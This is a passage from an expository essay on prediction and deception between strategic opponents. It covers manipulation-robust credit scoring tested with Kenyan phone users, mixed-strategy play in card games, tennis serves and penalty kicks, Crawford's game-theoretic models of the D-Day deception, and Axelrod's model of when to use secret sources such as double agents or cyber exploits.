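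(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the information she loses by giving the score too little weight, and the second is the error that faking adds. If she gives the score full weight, her error is 1, the same as if she ignored it. The error is smallest, at about 0.29, when the weight w is 0.59. Retraining settles at a higher weight, about 0.68, with an error of 0.32.

She has to stick to the lower weight even though a higher one would seem to fit her data better. With w at 0.59, people fake less, so the scores look more reliable than they would be at a higher weight. If she refitted her model to these scores, she would raise the weight to 0.74 and people would fake more.

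The opposite adjustment can also be right. If the people a lender wants to reach are those who can most easily change their scores, a changed score is evidence in their favour. Björkegren and colleagues show that manipulation can improve a forecast in such cases.

### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested this approach in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that base lending decisions on how they use their phones, and in 2018 an estimated 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they built an app that monitored phone use and paid people for appearing to have a particular characteristic, such as a high income.

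In some weeks participants got a flat payment whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour. In others the app rewarded one randomly chosen action, for example paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake. Texts were much easier to fake than calls, and outgoing calls were easier to fake than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of faking ability found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

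The researchers then compared a standard prediction rule with one they call strategy-robust, which accounted for these costs. To predict income, the standard rule added to a person's score for outgoing calls and subtracted from it for outgoing texts. The robust rule gave calls nearly the same weight but cut the penalty for outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, and added a penalty for evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

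In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they had a certain characteristic. It randomly assigned them to one of the rules and either kept the formula secret or revealed it. A typical formula, given in the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. People who saw the formula also got a calculator to try different amounts.

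The researchers measured how far each payment was from what the person's real characteristic called for. Averaged over all the characteristics they tested, the typical errors were:

| | Formula secret | Formula revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the standard rule made it 23% less accurate. Using and revealing the robust rule instead raised the error by only 9.3%. When both rules were public, the robust rule's advantage of 51 cents was statistically significant (p = 0.021). For income alone, the advantage was 19 cents and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.495). The robust rule's protection sacrificed little accuracy, since its error on data from weeks without incentives was only 8 cents larger than the standard rule's.

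Secrecy also worked well in this experiment. When people knew what the app was predicting but not how, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the formula rewarded, while 75% went the way it rewarded when they could see the formula. But participants had little chance to work out a secret formula over time, whereas the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months to do so.

The experiment supports the case for adjusting to manipulation, but it tested this under fairly mild conditions. The payments were small, each rule used at most three behaviours, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence to begin with. A lender with better data would have more accuracy to lose to manipulation, and her borrowers would gain more by faking their behaviour.

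The participants also faked less than the researchers' model predicted. Once people knew the formula, the standard rule's error was $4.64, well below the predicted $7.78. The prediction for the robust rule was close, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. A predictor who expects too much faking will discard useful evidence. When the researchers assumed far more variation in people's ability to fake, their model predicted the rules' performance less accurately than if they had ignored faking.

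An opponent may gain from a reputation for deception even when he deceives no one. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers chose policies using the prices in a market that forecast future events. They relied too little on the prices when some traders were trying to manipulate them. Suspicion of manipulation also worsened their decisions when nobody was manipulating the market.

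## How predictable people and machines are when they try not to be

Predicting an opponent from past behaviour works only if the opponent has habits. People who doubt that prediction gains much expect a determined opponent to have no habits, or to drop them once they put him at a disadvantage. Economists have tested this in games where predictable players lose money or points, first with students in laboratories and later with professional athletes.

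### Two tests of unpredictable play

Mixed-strategy equilibrium makes two predictions that an observer can check, and penalty kicks in soccer illustrate both. The goalkeeper can't wait to see where the ball is going, so he and the kicker in effect choose a side at the same time. The following scoring rates come from a lecture by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, who simplified the results of 1,417 professional kicks:

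| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the left | 58% | 95% |
| Kick to the right | 93% | 70% |

If the goalkeeper dives left 42% of the time, the kicker scores about 80% of the time on either side. If the goalkeeper dived left more often, kicks to the right would score more, and kickers would start to favour them. The theory therefore predicts that a player will have the same success rate with every choice he uses. Equal success rates are stronger evidence about the opponent's choices than about the player's own, because the goalkeeper's diving makes the kicker's two sides equally good.

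The theory also predicts that each choice will be independent of earlier ones. Equal success rates don't show that a player is unpredictable, because a kicker who strictly alternated between left and right could have them until someone noticed. A goalkeeper who noticed could foresee every kick, and on these figures the kicker could then do no better than shoot right every time and score 70%.

### A card game in the laboratory

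In many early experiments on mixed strategies, the right odds depended on how much the players valued each prize. *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games* (O'Neill, 1987) avoided this problem with a game in which each hand has only a winner and a loser. Each player holds an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both show one card at the same time. The first player wins if both show jokers or if they show two different number cards. Otherwise the second player wins. In the only equilibrium, each player shows the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time, and the first player wins 40% of the hands.

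Twenty-five pairs of people played 105 hands each, and the winner of each hand got a nickel. On average, they played each card and won almost exactly as often as the theory predicts. But the players differed from each other much more than they would have if they had all drawn cards at the equilibrium odds.

In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Walker and Wooders later tested the 50 players one by one. Ten players showed a statistically significant difference between their success with the joker and with the number cards, compared with the two or three expected if everyone had played the equilibrium. Fifteen players failed a test of whether their choices were independent of each other, and 13 of them had switched too often between the joker and the number cards.

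One player in the second role showed the joker 52 times and a number card 53 times, but he switched between them on 78 of 104 opportunities, or 75%. Independent choices would have led to about 52 switches. If his opponent had played the joker after each of his number cards and a number card after each of his jokers, she would have won about 62% of the hands, assuming he mixed his three number cards evenly and didn't catch on. She won 46 of the 105, or 44%, only slightly more than the 40% she could have guaranteed herself without noticing any pattern in his play.

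His mistake is common. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who try to produce random sequences switch too often and avoid long runs. Twenty tosses of a fair coin include a run of at least five heads or five tails about 46% of the time, but such a run doesn't look random to many people.

The players did try to exploit each other. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed O'Neill's data and found that several players' choices depended on their opponents' earlier choices. They infer that these players didn't believe their opponents were following the equilibrium. That belief was reasonable, since the opponents weren't following it, but reacting to an opponent's past cards is itself a habit. Brown and Rosenthal also found no sign that players came closer to equilibrium with experience, though they played only 105 hands.

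Talking things over helps with one of the two problems. In *Minimax Play by Teams*, Okano (2008) had students at the University of Tokyo play O'Neill's game with four colours instead of cards, either alone or in teams of two who discussed each choice. The teams did equally well with each colour, as the theory predicts, but the individuals didn't. Some individuals in the second role kept playing the colour that stood for the joker even though they kept losing with it. But the teams' choices still depended on their earlier ones, as the individuals' did.

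More individuals than teams also played all four colours equally often. This is a mistake in this game, though it may seem the natural way to be unpredictable. If the second player does it, the first can win 50% of the rounds instead of 40% by avoiding the joker. If the first player does it, the second can win 75% instead of 60% by always playing the joker.

### Tennis serves

Students playing for nickels have had little time to learn and not much reason to. Walker and Wooders therefore turned to professional tennis, where a receiver who knows which way the serve is going can return it much better. They model each serve as a small zero-sum game in which the server aims left or right while the receiver leans one way or the other. Their example, with hypothetical numbers chosen to resemble real matches, gives the server these chances of winning the point:

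| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium the server aims left 53% of the time, the receiver leans left two-thirds of the time, and the server wins 65% of the points.

Walker and Wooders watched videotapes of ten important men's tennis matches and recorded the direction of 3,026 first serves and who won each point. They divided each match into four parts, according to who was serving and from which side of the court, because the players' strengths may differ across them. The servers won 64% of the points when they served left and 65% when they served right. The win rates for the two directions differed significantly in only one of the 40 parts, when Pete Sampras served to Andre Agassi in the 1995 US Open final. Chance alone would produce two such cases on average.

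But the servers switched sides too often. Five of the 40 sequences failed the test of independence, three for too much switching and two for too little. Across all 40, the servers switched more than chance would explain (p = 0.001), though the excess was smaller than among O'Neill's card players.

The agreement on success rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because a test on only ten matches can easily miss a mistake by the players. If every receiver in the example above had leaned left half the time instead of two-thirds, servers would have won 68.5% of points when serving left and 61% when serving right. Walker and Wooders estimated that their test would have had only a 58% chance of detecting this mistake.

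### Penalty kicks

Researchers who study penalties have a different problem, because most kickers take only a few and seldom face the same goalkeeper twice. In *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) worked out which predictions still hold when the data combine many kickers and goalkeepers. One is that kickers should choose the centre of the goal more often than goalkeepers do, and they did so in the 459 kicks studied, which cover three years of elite French and Italian soccer. The evidence on individuals was less clear. Of the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, five had scoring rates that differed between directions at the 10% significance level, where about three would be expected by chance.

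Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, had more data on each player. From the 1,417 kicks that Jackson and colleagues used, he studied 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken part in at least 30 penalties over five years. Only two of the kickers scored at significantly different rates on the two sides. Players' choices were also independent of their earlier ones, unlike those of the card players and tennis players. Avoiding patterns may be easier in penalties, because a tennis player serves again within a minute or so and remembers where the last serve went, whereas a kicker may wait weeks for his next penalty and then face a different goalkeeper.

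Pooling results against different opponents can also make good play look like a mistake. Suppose a kicker scores 70% of the time against a strong goalkeeper and 90% against a weak one, whichever side he chooses. If he takes eight of ten kicks to the right against the strong goalkeeper and eight of ten to the left against the weak one, his combined scoring rate is 86% on the left and 74% on the right. It looks as if he should kick left more often, although he scores equally well on both sides against each goalkeeper. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* avoided this problem with a training-ground experiment in which the same kickers and goalkeepers faced each other repeatedly. Most players behaved as the theory predicts, but treating their opponents as interchangeable produced false evidence that they didn't.

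### Half a million serves

The largest study of this kind, *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023), analysed nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 tennis matches. Its data came from Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball in major tournaments. This should be enough data to detect even a small mistake. If the receivers in the example above all leaned left 65% of the time instead of 66.7%, the server's chances on the two sides would differ by less than one percentage point. A simulated data set about the size of the men's would still reveal this 85% of the time.

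Men's success rates passed this demanding test on both first and second serves, while women's passed less clearly. The test includes a random draw, so Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times. For women's first serves, it rejected equal success rates in 45% of the runs. The rejections came from matches in which the receiver ranked below the median of 17th in the world. When the receiver ranked higher, the servers' success rates were equal.

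Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men face stronger pressure to get this right. Men serve faster, and 8.7% of their first serves are aces, compared with 4.4% for women. A man who leans the wrong way too often may lose so many points that he never reaches the tournaments in the data, while a woman can make up for the same mistake later in the rally.

Both men and women switched sides too often. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that the habit is weaker among higher-ranked men. Having just served right instead of left lowers the odds of serving right again by about 40% for a man ranked 128th, but by only about 4% for the man ranked first. Among women, it roughly halves the odds at every rank.

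Gauriot and colleagues illustrate the habit of switching sides with a server who divides serves evenly between left and right. After a serve to the right, they put the chance that the next one also goes right at 41.8% for a man and 34.1% for a woman. These figures seem too low, because they assume that the chance of serving right is still 50% after a serve to the left, and such a player would serve left more than half the time. The average correlation between one serve and the next is −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. At those correlations, men who serve equally to both sides would switch about 54% of the time, and women 57.5%.

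### What the habit is worth

A receiver who expected a switch every time would therefore be right slightly more often than chance. In Walker and Wooders's example, the server still aims left 53% of the time overall but switches sides as often as the average man. A receiver who leans left after each serve to the right, and right after each serve to the left, reduces the server's chance of winning a point from 65% to about 64%. If the receiver could foresee every serve, the server's best option would be to serve left every time and win 58% of points. Exploiting the habit therefore helps the receiver about a seventh as much as perfect foresight would.

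In tennis, a small advantage on each point becomes a larger advantage over a game, because winning a game takes several points. If the server's chance of winning each point falls from 65% to 64%, his chance of winning the game falls from 83% to 81%.

The receiver also has to discover the habit. It takes about 540 serves to distinguish a 54% switching rate clearly from an even split. In the long matches Walker and Wooders studied, a player hit an average of 76 first serves from each side of the court, so a receiver who treated the two sides separately would need about seven matches against the same server. An opponent could have detected the habit of the card player who switched 75% of the time in about 16 hands. The professionals may keep their habit because it is too slight for an opponent to notice during a match, though someone with years of records could find it.

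Excess switching may also be a sound strategy. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* that serving or returning a ball can affect how well a player handles the next one. If a receiver returns a serve better when it comes to the same place as the last one, the server has good reason to switch more often. Both players may then be in equilibrium, where the receiver already allows for the extra switching and would gain nothing by anticipating a switch more often.

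### Do the best servers leave points unwon?

Anderson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most elite servers, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, aren't in equilibrium, because they had a better chance of winning when they served in some directions than in others. The analysis used a public database of point-by-point records, with roughly ten times as many serves for each pair of opponents as Walker and Wooders had. It also accounted for serves aimed at the receiver's body, and for the possibility that the best direction depends on the score and on where the last two first serves went.

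Anderson and colleagues then calculated how each server could best exploit these differences if the receiver didn't react. Nadal would win 91.5% of his service games against Djokovic instead of 71%, and Djokovic would win 93.7% against Nadal instead of 83%. They found significant gains for all 94 combinations of server, receiver and court surface for which they had enough data. They think the servers choose sensibly given their beliefs, but misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths.

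These gains look suspiciously large. If Nadal has the same chance of winning each point, he would have to raise it from about 59% to 71% to win that many games. That is a bigger gain than in Walker and Wooders's example, where a server who always knows which way the receiver is leaning goes from 65% to 75%. Nadal would supposedly do this without any such knowledge, just by choosing directions better. The comparison is rough, because the example is hypothetical and omits body serves. Anderson and colleagues also still found significant gains when they repeated their calculations to allow for errors in their estimates.

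A player also couldn't collect these gains for long. The best strategies Anderson and colleagues found use one fixed serve direction in each situation, and the researchers don't recommend them because receivers would eventually learn the pattern. They also calculated strategies that keep some randomness, which would be harder to detect and would still help.

Their results don't directly contradict those of Gauriot and colleagues. A server may win equally often on the left and the right over a whole match while doing better on the left at some scores and on the right at others. But a receiver who knew the server well could exploit these score-by-score patterns, and so could a server who knew the receiver.

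Professionals in other sports sometimes do worse. *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) is about baseball and American football. According to Anderson and colleagues, there is strong evidence against equilibrium play in where baseball pitchers throw and in what football teams do on first down, while penalty kicks in soccer strongly support the theory. Long experience and high stakes don't seem to be enough by themselves to make people unpredictable.

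### Does the skill carry over?

If professionals learn a general skill of being unpredictable, they should be able to use it in unfamiliar games. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional soccer players play a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick. The professionals played very close to the equilibrium and made each choice independently of their earlier ones, while college students did neither.

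In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010), Levitt, List and Reiley couldn't reproduce this result. They tested four groups, including professional soccer players, and none played close to equilibrium. They also had professionals play against preprogrammed computers and questioned them afterwards. They think the most likely explanation is that professionals can randomise in the setting they know but can't transfer this skill to a laboratory. Wooders has since argued that Palacios-Huerta and Volij's own data don't fit the equilibrium.

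The dispute matters to anyone who wants to apply the sports results elsewhere. A tennis player serves thousands of times and learns within seconds whether each serve worked. A general may face a comparable choice only a few times in a career, with no chance to learn the right odds by practice. If skill at being unpredictable doesn't transfer, he may behave more like O'Neill's card players than like Federer. But he also gives a predictor far fewer past choices to learn from.

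### Programs as predictors and as players

A computer program can exploit excess switching with very little information. In matching pennies, it could track how often its opponent switches sides and bet on a switch whenever the opponent has switched more than half the time. It would win an average of 0.5 a round against someone who switched as often as the card player above. It would win less than 0.09 a round against someone who switched as often as the average male tennis player, and it would need hundreds of rounds to reliably distinguish the habit from chance.

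A program can draw each choice from a random-number generator and so, like a person who tosses a coin, avoid switching too often. But it also needs the right odds. A program that played all four of O'Neill's cards with equal probability would have no pattern for a predictor to find, yet in the second role it would lose half its hands to an opponent who never played the joker. The right odds in that game follow from its rules, but in tennis they depend on how well each player serves and returns in each direction, and if Anderson and colleagues are right, even the best players misjudge this.

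## What each side knows about the other's knowledge

Being predictable helps a side only if it knows the other side can predict it. In the commitment game, the predicted player gained only because he expected the other player to see his choice. If she could see it without his knowing, he would choose as before and gain nothing.

Secret prediction works the other way round. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies has a hidden mirror that shows her opponent's coin. She wins every round until he finds the mirror. He can then show the mirror heads and turn the coin over under his hand, and she loses every round until she realises that he knows. After that she can play the opposite of what the mirror shows, and she wins again until he realises this. Each discovery about what the other player knows reverses the result, even though the mirror stays the same.

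People who recommend openness and people who recommend secrecy may both be right if they are considering opponents who know different things. Deception is especially sensitive to what the opponent knows, because a lie that the opponent recognises can give away the truth.

### A lie that costs nothing

In 1944 the Allies displayed a fake army in southeast England to suggest that they would invade France at Calais, close to England, and then landed in Normandy. The economist Vincent Crawford found it puzzling that the Germans believed a message an enemy could easily fake. He also found it puzzling that the Allies, if they expected the Germans to believe it, didn't pretend to prepare for Normandy and land at Calais, which was the better place to attack if the Germans left it undefended.

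*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models the invasion as a zero-sum game. The table gives the Allies' payoffs from one of its numerical examples, and the Germans get the negative of each.

| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 1.4 | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

The Allies send a free message, "Calais" or "Normandy", before both sides choose. If everyone is fully rational and knows that everyone else is, the message has no effect. If the Germans could learn anything useful from it, that would help them and hurt the Allies, so the Allies would do better to make it meaningless. The two sides then play the mixed equilibrium, in which the Allies attack Calais 42% of the time, the Germans defend it 58% of the time, and the Allies' expected payoff is 0.58.

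Crawford solves this by assuming that some people reason only a fixed number of steps. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender who reasons one step further expects the receiver to believe him, so he lies. A receiver who expects this lie assumes the opposite of what she hears. A sender who expects that reaction tells the truth, and so on.

Crawford's later paper *Deceived while Rational?* (2019) takes an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The general Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. His fleeing enemy, Cao Cao, takes the fires for a bluff and chooses that road. The fires accurately signaled Kongming's position, and the ambush worked because Cao Cao expected the signal to be false.

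In the invasion game, all the senders who reason a fixed number of steps attack Calais. The simplest sender announces that he will attack Calais, and each of the others is certain that his message has drawn the defenders to Normandy. They differ only in what they announce, so Crawford can group them into liars, who announce Normandy, and truth-tellers, who announce Calais. He likewise groups the receivers into believers and inverters.

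He then adds sophisticated players on both sides, who know how common each kind of player is and choose their best response to the mixture. Suppose 45% of possible German commanders are believers, 15% are inverters and 40% are sophisticated. Among possible Allied commanders, 60% are liars, 20% are truth-tellers and 20% are sophisticated. These shares are hypothetical, but they satisfy Crawford's conditions for the D-Day outcome. In equilibrium, a sophisticated German always defends Calais, so a sophisticated Allied commander faces these options:

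| Announcement and attack | Germans who defend the wrong place | Allies' expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Announce Calais, attack Normandy | Believers and sophisticated | 0.85 |
| Announce Normandy, attack Calais | Believers | 0.63 |
| Announce Normandy, attack Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated | 0.55 |
| Announce Calais, attack Calais | Inverters | 0.21 |

He therefore announces Calais and attacks Normandy. He gives up the larger prize at Calais because sophisticated Germans will be there whatever he announces.

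The sophisticated German defends Calais whichever message she hears. If she hears "Calais", the sender is equally likely to be a truth-teller who will attack there or a sophisticated commander who will attack Normandy. Her expected loss is half of 1, or 0.5, if she defends Calais, and half of 1.4, or 0.7, if she defends Normandy. She therefore defends Calais, even though she knows the message may well be a trick. If she hears "Normandy", the sender must be a liar, so she defends Calais and loses nothing.

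On average she loses 0.2, while a believer loses 1.04. The lie succeeds against both, but only the believer has a false belief.

The result changes if more of the Germans are believers. If believers are three times as common as inverters and make up more than 58% of the Germans, a sophisticated Allied commander does better to announce Normandy and attack Calais. Crawford considers this less realistic. In his 2019 lecture he goes further, claiming that no sensible equilibrium has sophisticated Allies trying for Calais. That seems too strong, since his own model has them do so under the conditions above.

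The lie also stops working if the Germans think it is likely enough. If sophisticated Allied commanders were more than 1.4 times as common as truth-tellers, a German who heard "Calais" would do better to defend Normandy. When sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, they have to randomise, and everyone's expected payoff is the same as it would be without messages.

### How many steps people take

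Crawford's explanation requires that some people fail to think through what others know. He describes an experiment by Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues that tested this with a bet. There are three equally likely states, A, B and C. If both players accept the bet, they receive these amounts, and if either refuses, each gets 10:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Second player | 0 | 30 | 5 |

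The first player learns only whether the state is C, and the second learns only whether it is A. Both know that this is how the game works.

In state A, the second player knows he would get nothing, so he refuses. If the first player learns that the state isn't C, she can work out that he will accept only in state B, where she would get 5, so she should refuse. If the second player learns that the state isn't A, he can work out that she will accept only in state C, where he would get 5, so he should refuse too. No bet should ever take place, yet about half the subjects chose to bet. The subjects' choices fell into groups that matched one, two or three steps of this reasoning, plus a group that matched none.

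A laboratory experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer found a similar response to lies. A sender who knew a number from 1 to 5 reported a number to a receiver, who then had to guess the true one. When the sender earned most from a guess 2 above the truth, the only equilibrium was for the report to reveal nothing and for the receiver to ignore it. In practice, senders exaggerated, but their reports still rose with the true number, and receivers trusted the reports more than they should have.

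These subjects were new to the games, and a general staff with months to prepare may reason through more steps than they did. But the staff rarely has earlier invasions to learn from when judging how many steps the enemy takes.

### Feints that use real forces

D-Day can also be explained without assuming that anyone reasoned badly. In a model by the economists Hendricks and McAfee, which Crawford summarises, the attacker divides a fixed force between two places before attacking one of them. The defender gets a noisy signal about the division and then divides his own force. Any troops the attacker sends to the other place are missing from the attack, so this feint weakens it, unlike a radio message.

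If the signal is poor, the attacker puts most of the force in one place, chosen at random, and the defender sends everything to the place the signal indicates. If the signal is good, the attacker sometimes puts the smaller force at the place he means to attack. He does this just often enough to make the signal useless, and the defender randomises. In every equilibrium, the attacker sometimes feints, and some of these feints succeed.

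Crawford thinks this fits D-Day badly. Dummy tanks and false radio traffic took few resources compared with the divisions that the attacker must divert in the model. The model also treats the two places as identical, so it can't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais instead of Normandy. And its equilibria require both sides to randomise with finely balanced probabilities, which is hard to imagine in a battle fought only once.

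The first objection is only partly right, because the Allies supported their story with real bombing, which used aircraft and crews they needed elsewhere. But the other two are strong, especially the second. Crawford also admits that the real invasion was much more complex than his model of it.

### What the Germans believed

Historians can say more about how the Allies' deception affected German plans than about how many steps of reasoning anyone used. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) distinguishes deceptions that increase ambiguity from deceptions that mislead. The Allies used both. Their overall plan, Bodyguard, threatened Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, which helped keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans. One part of it, Fortitude South, falsely indicated that the main attack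 would come at Calais.

Ambiguity reduces a predictor's accuracy to chance, while misdirection makes it worse than chance. Misdirection offers the deceiver more but is more dangerous if the other side discovers it. A German who learned that the army opposite Calais was fake would have had good reason to look at Normandy, whereas one who learned only that some of Bodyguard's threats were false would still have had to work out which.

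Fortitude South kept misleading the Germans after the landings because it presented Normandy as the prelude to a larger invasion at Calais. Powerful German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after D-Day. Allied commanders later reported, in an account reproduced on the Sons of Liberty Museum's website, that no division of the German Fifteenth Army moved west until 25 July. They attributed the delay to the threat from southeast England and cited interrogations of senior Germans.

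That evidence is useful, but it comes from the people who ran the deception and from officers who had reason to blame their defeat on a trick. Hitler and most of his generals were already fairly sure that the main attack would come at Calais, but they spread forces from Belgium to Cherbourg in case they were wrong. Daniel and colleagues therefore place Fortitude South about three-quarters of the way from complete confusion to complete misdirection. It is hard to determine how much the deception added to what the Germans would have believed anyway.

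Existing beliefs make deception easier. Richards Heuer, who wrote the study's chapter on psychology, argues that people who have been warned of a deception still tend to favour what they first believed. If so, telling the Germans that the Allies might be lying wouldn't have been enough to keep them from being deceived.

### Using a secret without losing it

The Allies also knew a good deal about what the Germans believed. Ultra, the British name for intelligence from decoded enemy messages, let them check whether their lies were working without the Germans knowing. Daniel and colleagues identify such feedback as a key element of successful deception. Much of the false information reached Germany through the Double Cross system, in which the British controlled German spies in Britain and wrote their reports.

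Acting on secret intelligence may expose its source. If a convoy takes a secret route and finds enemy bombers waiting, the side that sent it may suspect a leak. To prevent this, British commanders often sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy that Ultra had located, so that the crews would see the plane and think it had found them.

One famous story about protecting Ultra is probably false, though the need to protect it was real. In *Bodyguard of Lies*, Anthony Cave Brown claimed that the British knew German bombers would attack Coventry in November 1940 and let the raid go ahead to avoid revealing that they could read German messages. Axelrod notes in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) that Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed this. Later historians have mostly agreed with them, because the decoded messages warned of a large raid but didn't clearly identify Coventry as the target.

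A double agent poses a similar problem. He has to send enough true information for the enemy to trust him, and a big lie may use up that trust. Joel Sobel modelled this in 1985 with a sender who may be a friend or an enemy. A friend always tells the truth, and an enemy does too until something important enough to lie about comes along, when he relies on his reputation to be believed. The receiver should therefore expect a long record of honest reports from either of them.

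A source can also remain trusted after being used to deceive. Three days after D-Day, Juan Pujol, a double agent whom the British called Garbo, told the Germans that the Normandy landings were a diversion from a main invasion at Calais. The Germans went on trusting him and awarded him the Iron Cross that summer. The Calais invasion never came, but that didn't prove he had lied, because the Allies could have changed their plans.

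In *Dynamic Deception*, Anderson and Smith (2013) study a player who can exploit a secret gradually while rivals partly observe how intensively he acts on it. They calculate how long his advantage lasts. In their model, he can also spend resources to obscure his actions.

### When to spend it

The political scientist Robert Axelrod asked when a side should risk a source of this kind and when it should save it for something more important. He had double agents, broken codes and new weapons in mind. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applied his model to secret ways into an opponent's computers.

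Let s be the stakes today, which the owner of the source knows. The owner doesn't know future stakes, only how likely each level is. If the owner uses the source, it survives to the next period with probability S, which Axelrod and Iliev call its Stealth. If the owner doesn't use it, it survives with probability P, its Persistence. Gains in the next period count for a fraction w of gains today. The owner picks a threshold T and uses the source whenever the stakes are at least T. The value of having the source is then

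V = Pr(s ≥ T)(G + wSV) + Pr(s < T)wPV,

where G is the average gain on the occasions when the owner uses it. The first part covers those occasions, when the owner collects the gain and may keep the source. The second covers the occasions when the owner waits.

The best threshold follows from comparing the two choices at given stakes. Using the source is worth s + wSV, and saving it is worth wPV. So the owner should use it when

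s ≥ w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side is the future value that the owner gives up, on average, by using the source now.

Suppose a die sets the stakes in each period, from 1 to 6, w is 0.99, and the source certainly won't survive being used (S = 0). If an unused source has a 99% chance of lasting until the next period, the owner should wait for a six, and V is about 5.46, compared with 3.5 for using the source immediately. If the chance is only 50%, the owner should use it on a two or higher. V is then about 3.63, so waiting gains little when the source may soon disappear anyway.

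Greater Stealth lowers the threshold. If a source with P = 0.99 survives half of its uses, the owner should act on a five or a six, and the source is worth about 10.1. If using the source doesn't endanger it at all, the owner has no reason to wait. So an owner should be more patient with a source that lasts longer when unused and less patient with one that is harder to detect in use, although both qualities make a source more valuable.

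Rare but very large stakes also favour waiting. If the six faces of the die pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, even the owner whose source has a 50% chance of lasting should wait for a roll that pays 8 or more.

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone might soon have fixed, so it probably had low Persistence. But it hid its effects from the plant's control panel and went undetected for 17 months. Under the model, low Persistence, good Stealth and high stakes favor using the worm quickly, which its makers apparently did.

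This is weak support for the model, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the stakes after the event. They explain Iran's hasty attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco by supposing that Iran thought the stakes were high, but the same assumption could explain almost any early attack.

Axelrod and Iliev find one case that they think was a mistake according to the model. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need, to make Japan release a captured fishing captain. Japan gave in within days, but other countries then began to invest in their own supplies. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China should have saved this power for something bigger, because China could use it only once. But when China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, manufacturers abroad again ran short, so the power lasted longer than they thought.

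The model also leaves out the opponent's reasoning. In it, she either fails to notice the source or notices it with a fixed probability. A careful opponent might ask why a source has been so reliable on small matters and trust it less as the stakes rise. The owner would then gain less by waiting. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that a fuller treatment would let both sides learn about each other.

### Does better observation leave less room for surprise?

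If sources of surprise are best saved for large stakes, an opponent's record in small matters is weak evidence of what it will do in large ones. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions when the stakes are highest.

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes of each round, and a deceiver lets his opponent predict him correctly unless the die shows a six, when he fools her completely. Her forecasts are right 83% of the time. If the stakes run from 1 to 6, the sixes make up 29% of everything at stake. If the stakes double with each face, from 1 to 32, the sixes make up 51%, so she is wrong about more than half of what is at stake despite her 83% accuracy.

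A decision-maker can't avoid the problem by distrusting everything. Axelrod argued that she has to trust something, in reply to the sociologist Erving Goffman's suggestion that nothing may seem trustworthy when the stakes are high enough. Negotiators can sometimes keep the stakes from rising that high. Axelrod suggests, for example, dividing a troop withdrawal into stages that matter about equally, so that no stage is worth saving a surprise for.

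He also makes the more surprising claim that the room for deception may increase as observation improves. One reason may follow from Jervis's indices. A commander with only rumours will keep troops in reserve, while one with good photographs may act on them, and so has more to lose if the enemy has staged what they show. Better observation also exposes her to more of the enemy's false evidence.

Hendricks and McAfee's model partly supports the claim. Reducing the noise in the defender's signal hurts the attacker when the signal is poor, but helps the attacker once the signal is fairly good.

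Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 shows how a deceiver can use evidence that he can't hide. The Germans couldn't conceal the build-up along the border, so they presented it as an exercise connected with the planned invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected an ultimatum before any attack. Barton Whaley, who pioneered the systematic study of military deception, concluded that the deception left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Stalin had misjudged the purpose of the troops, so a clearer view of them would not have corrected his mistake.

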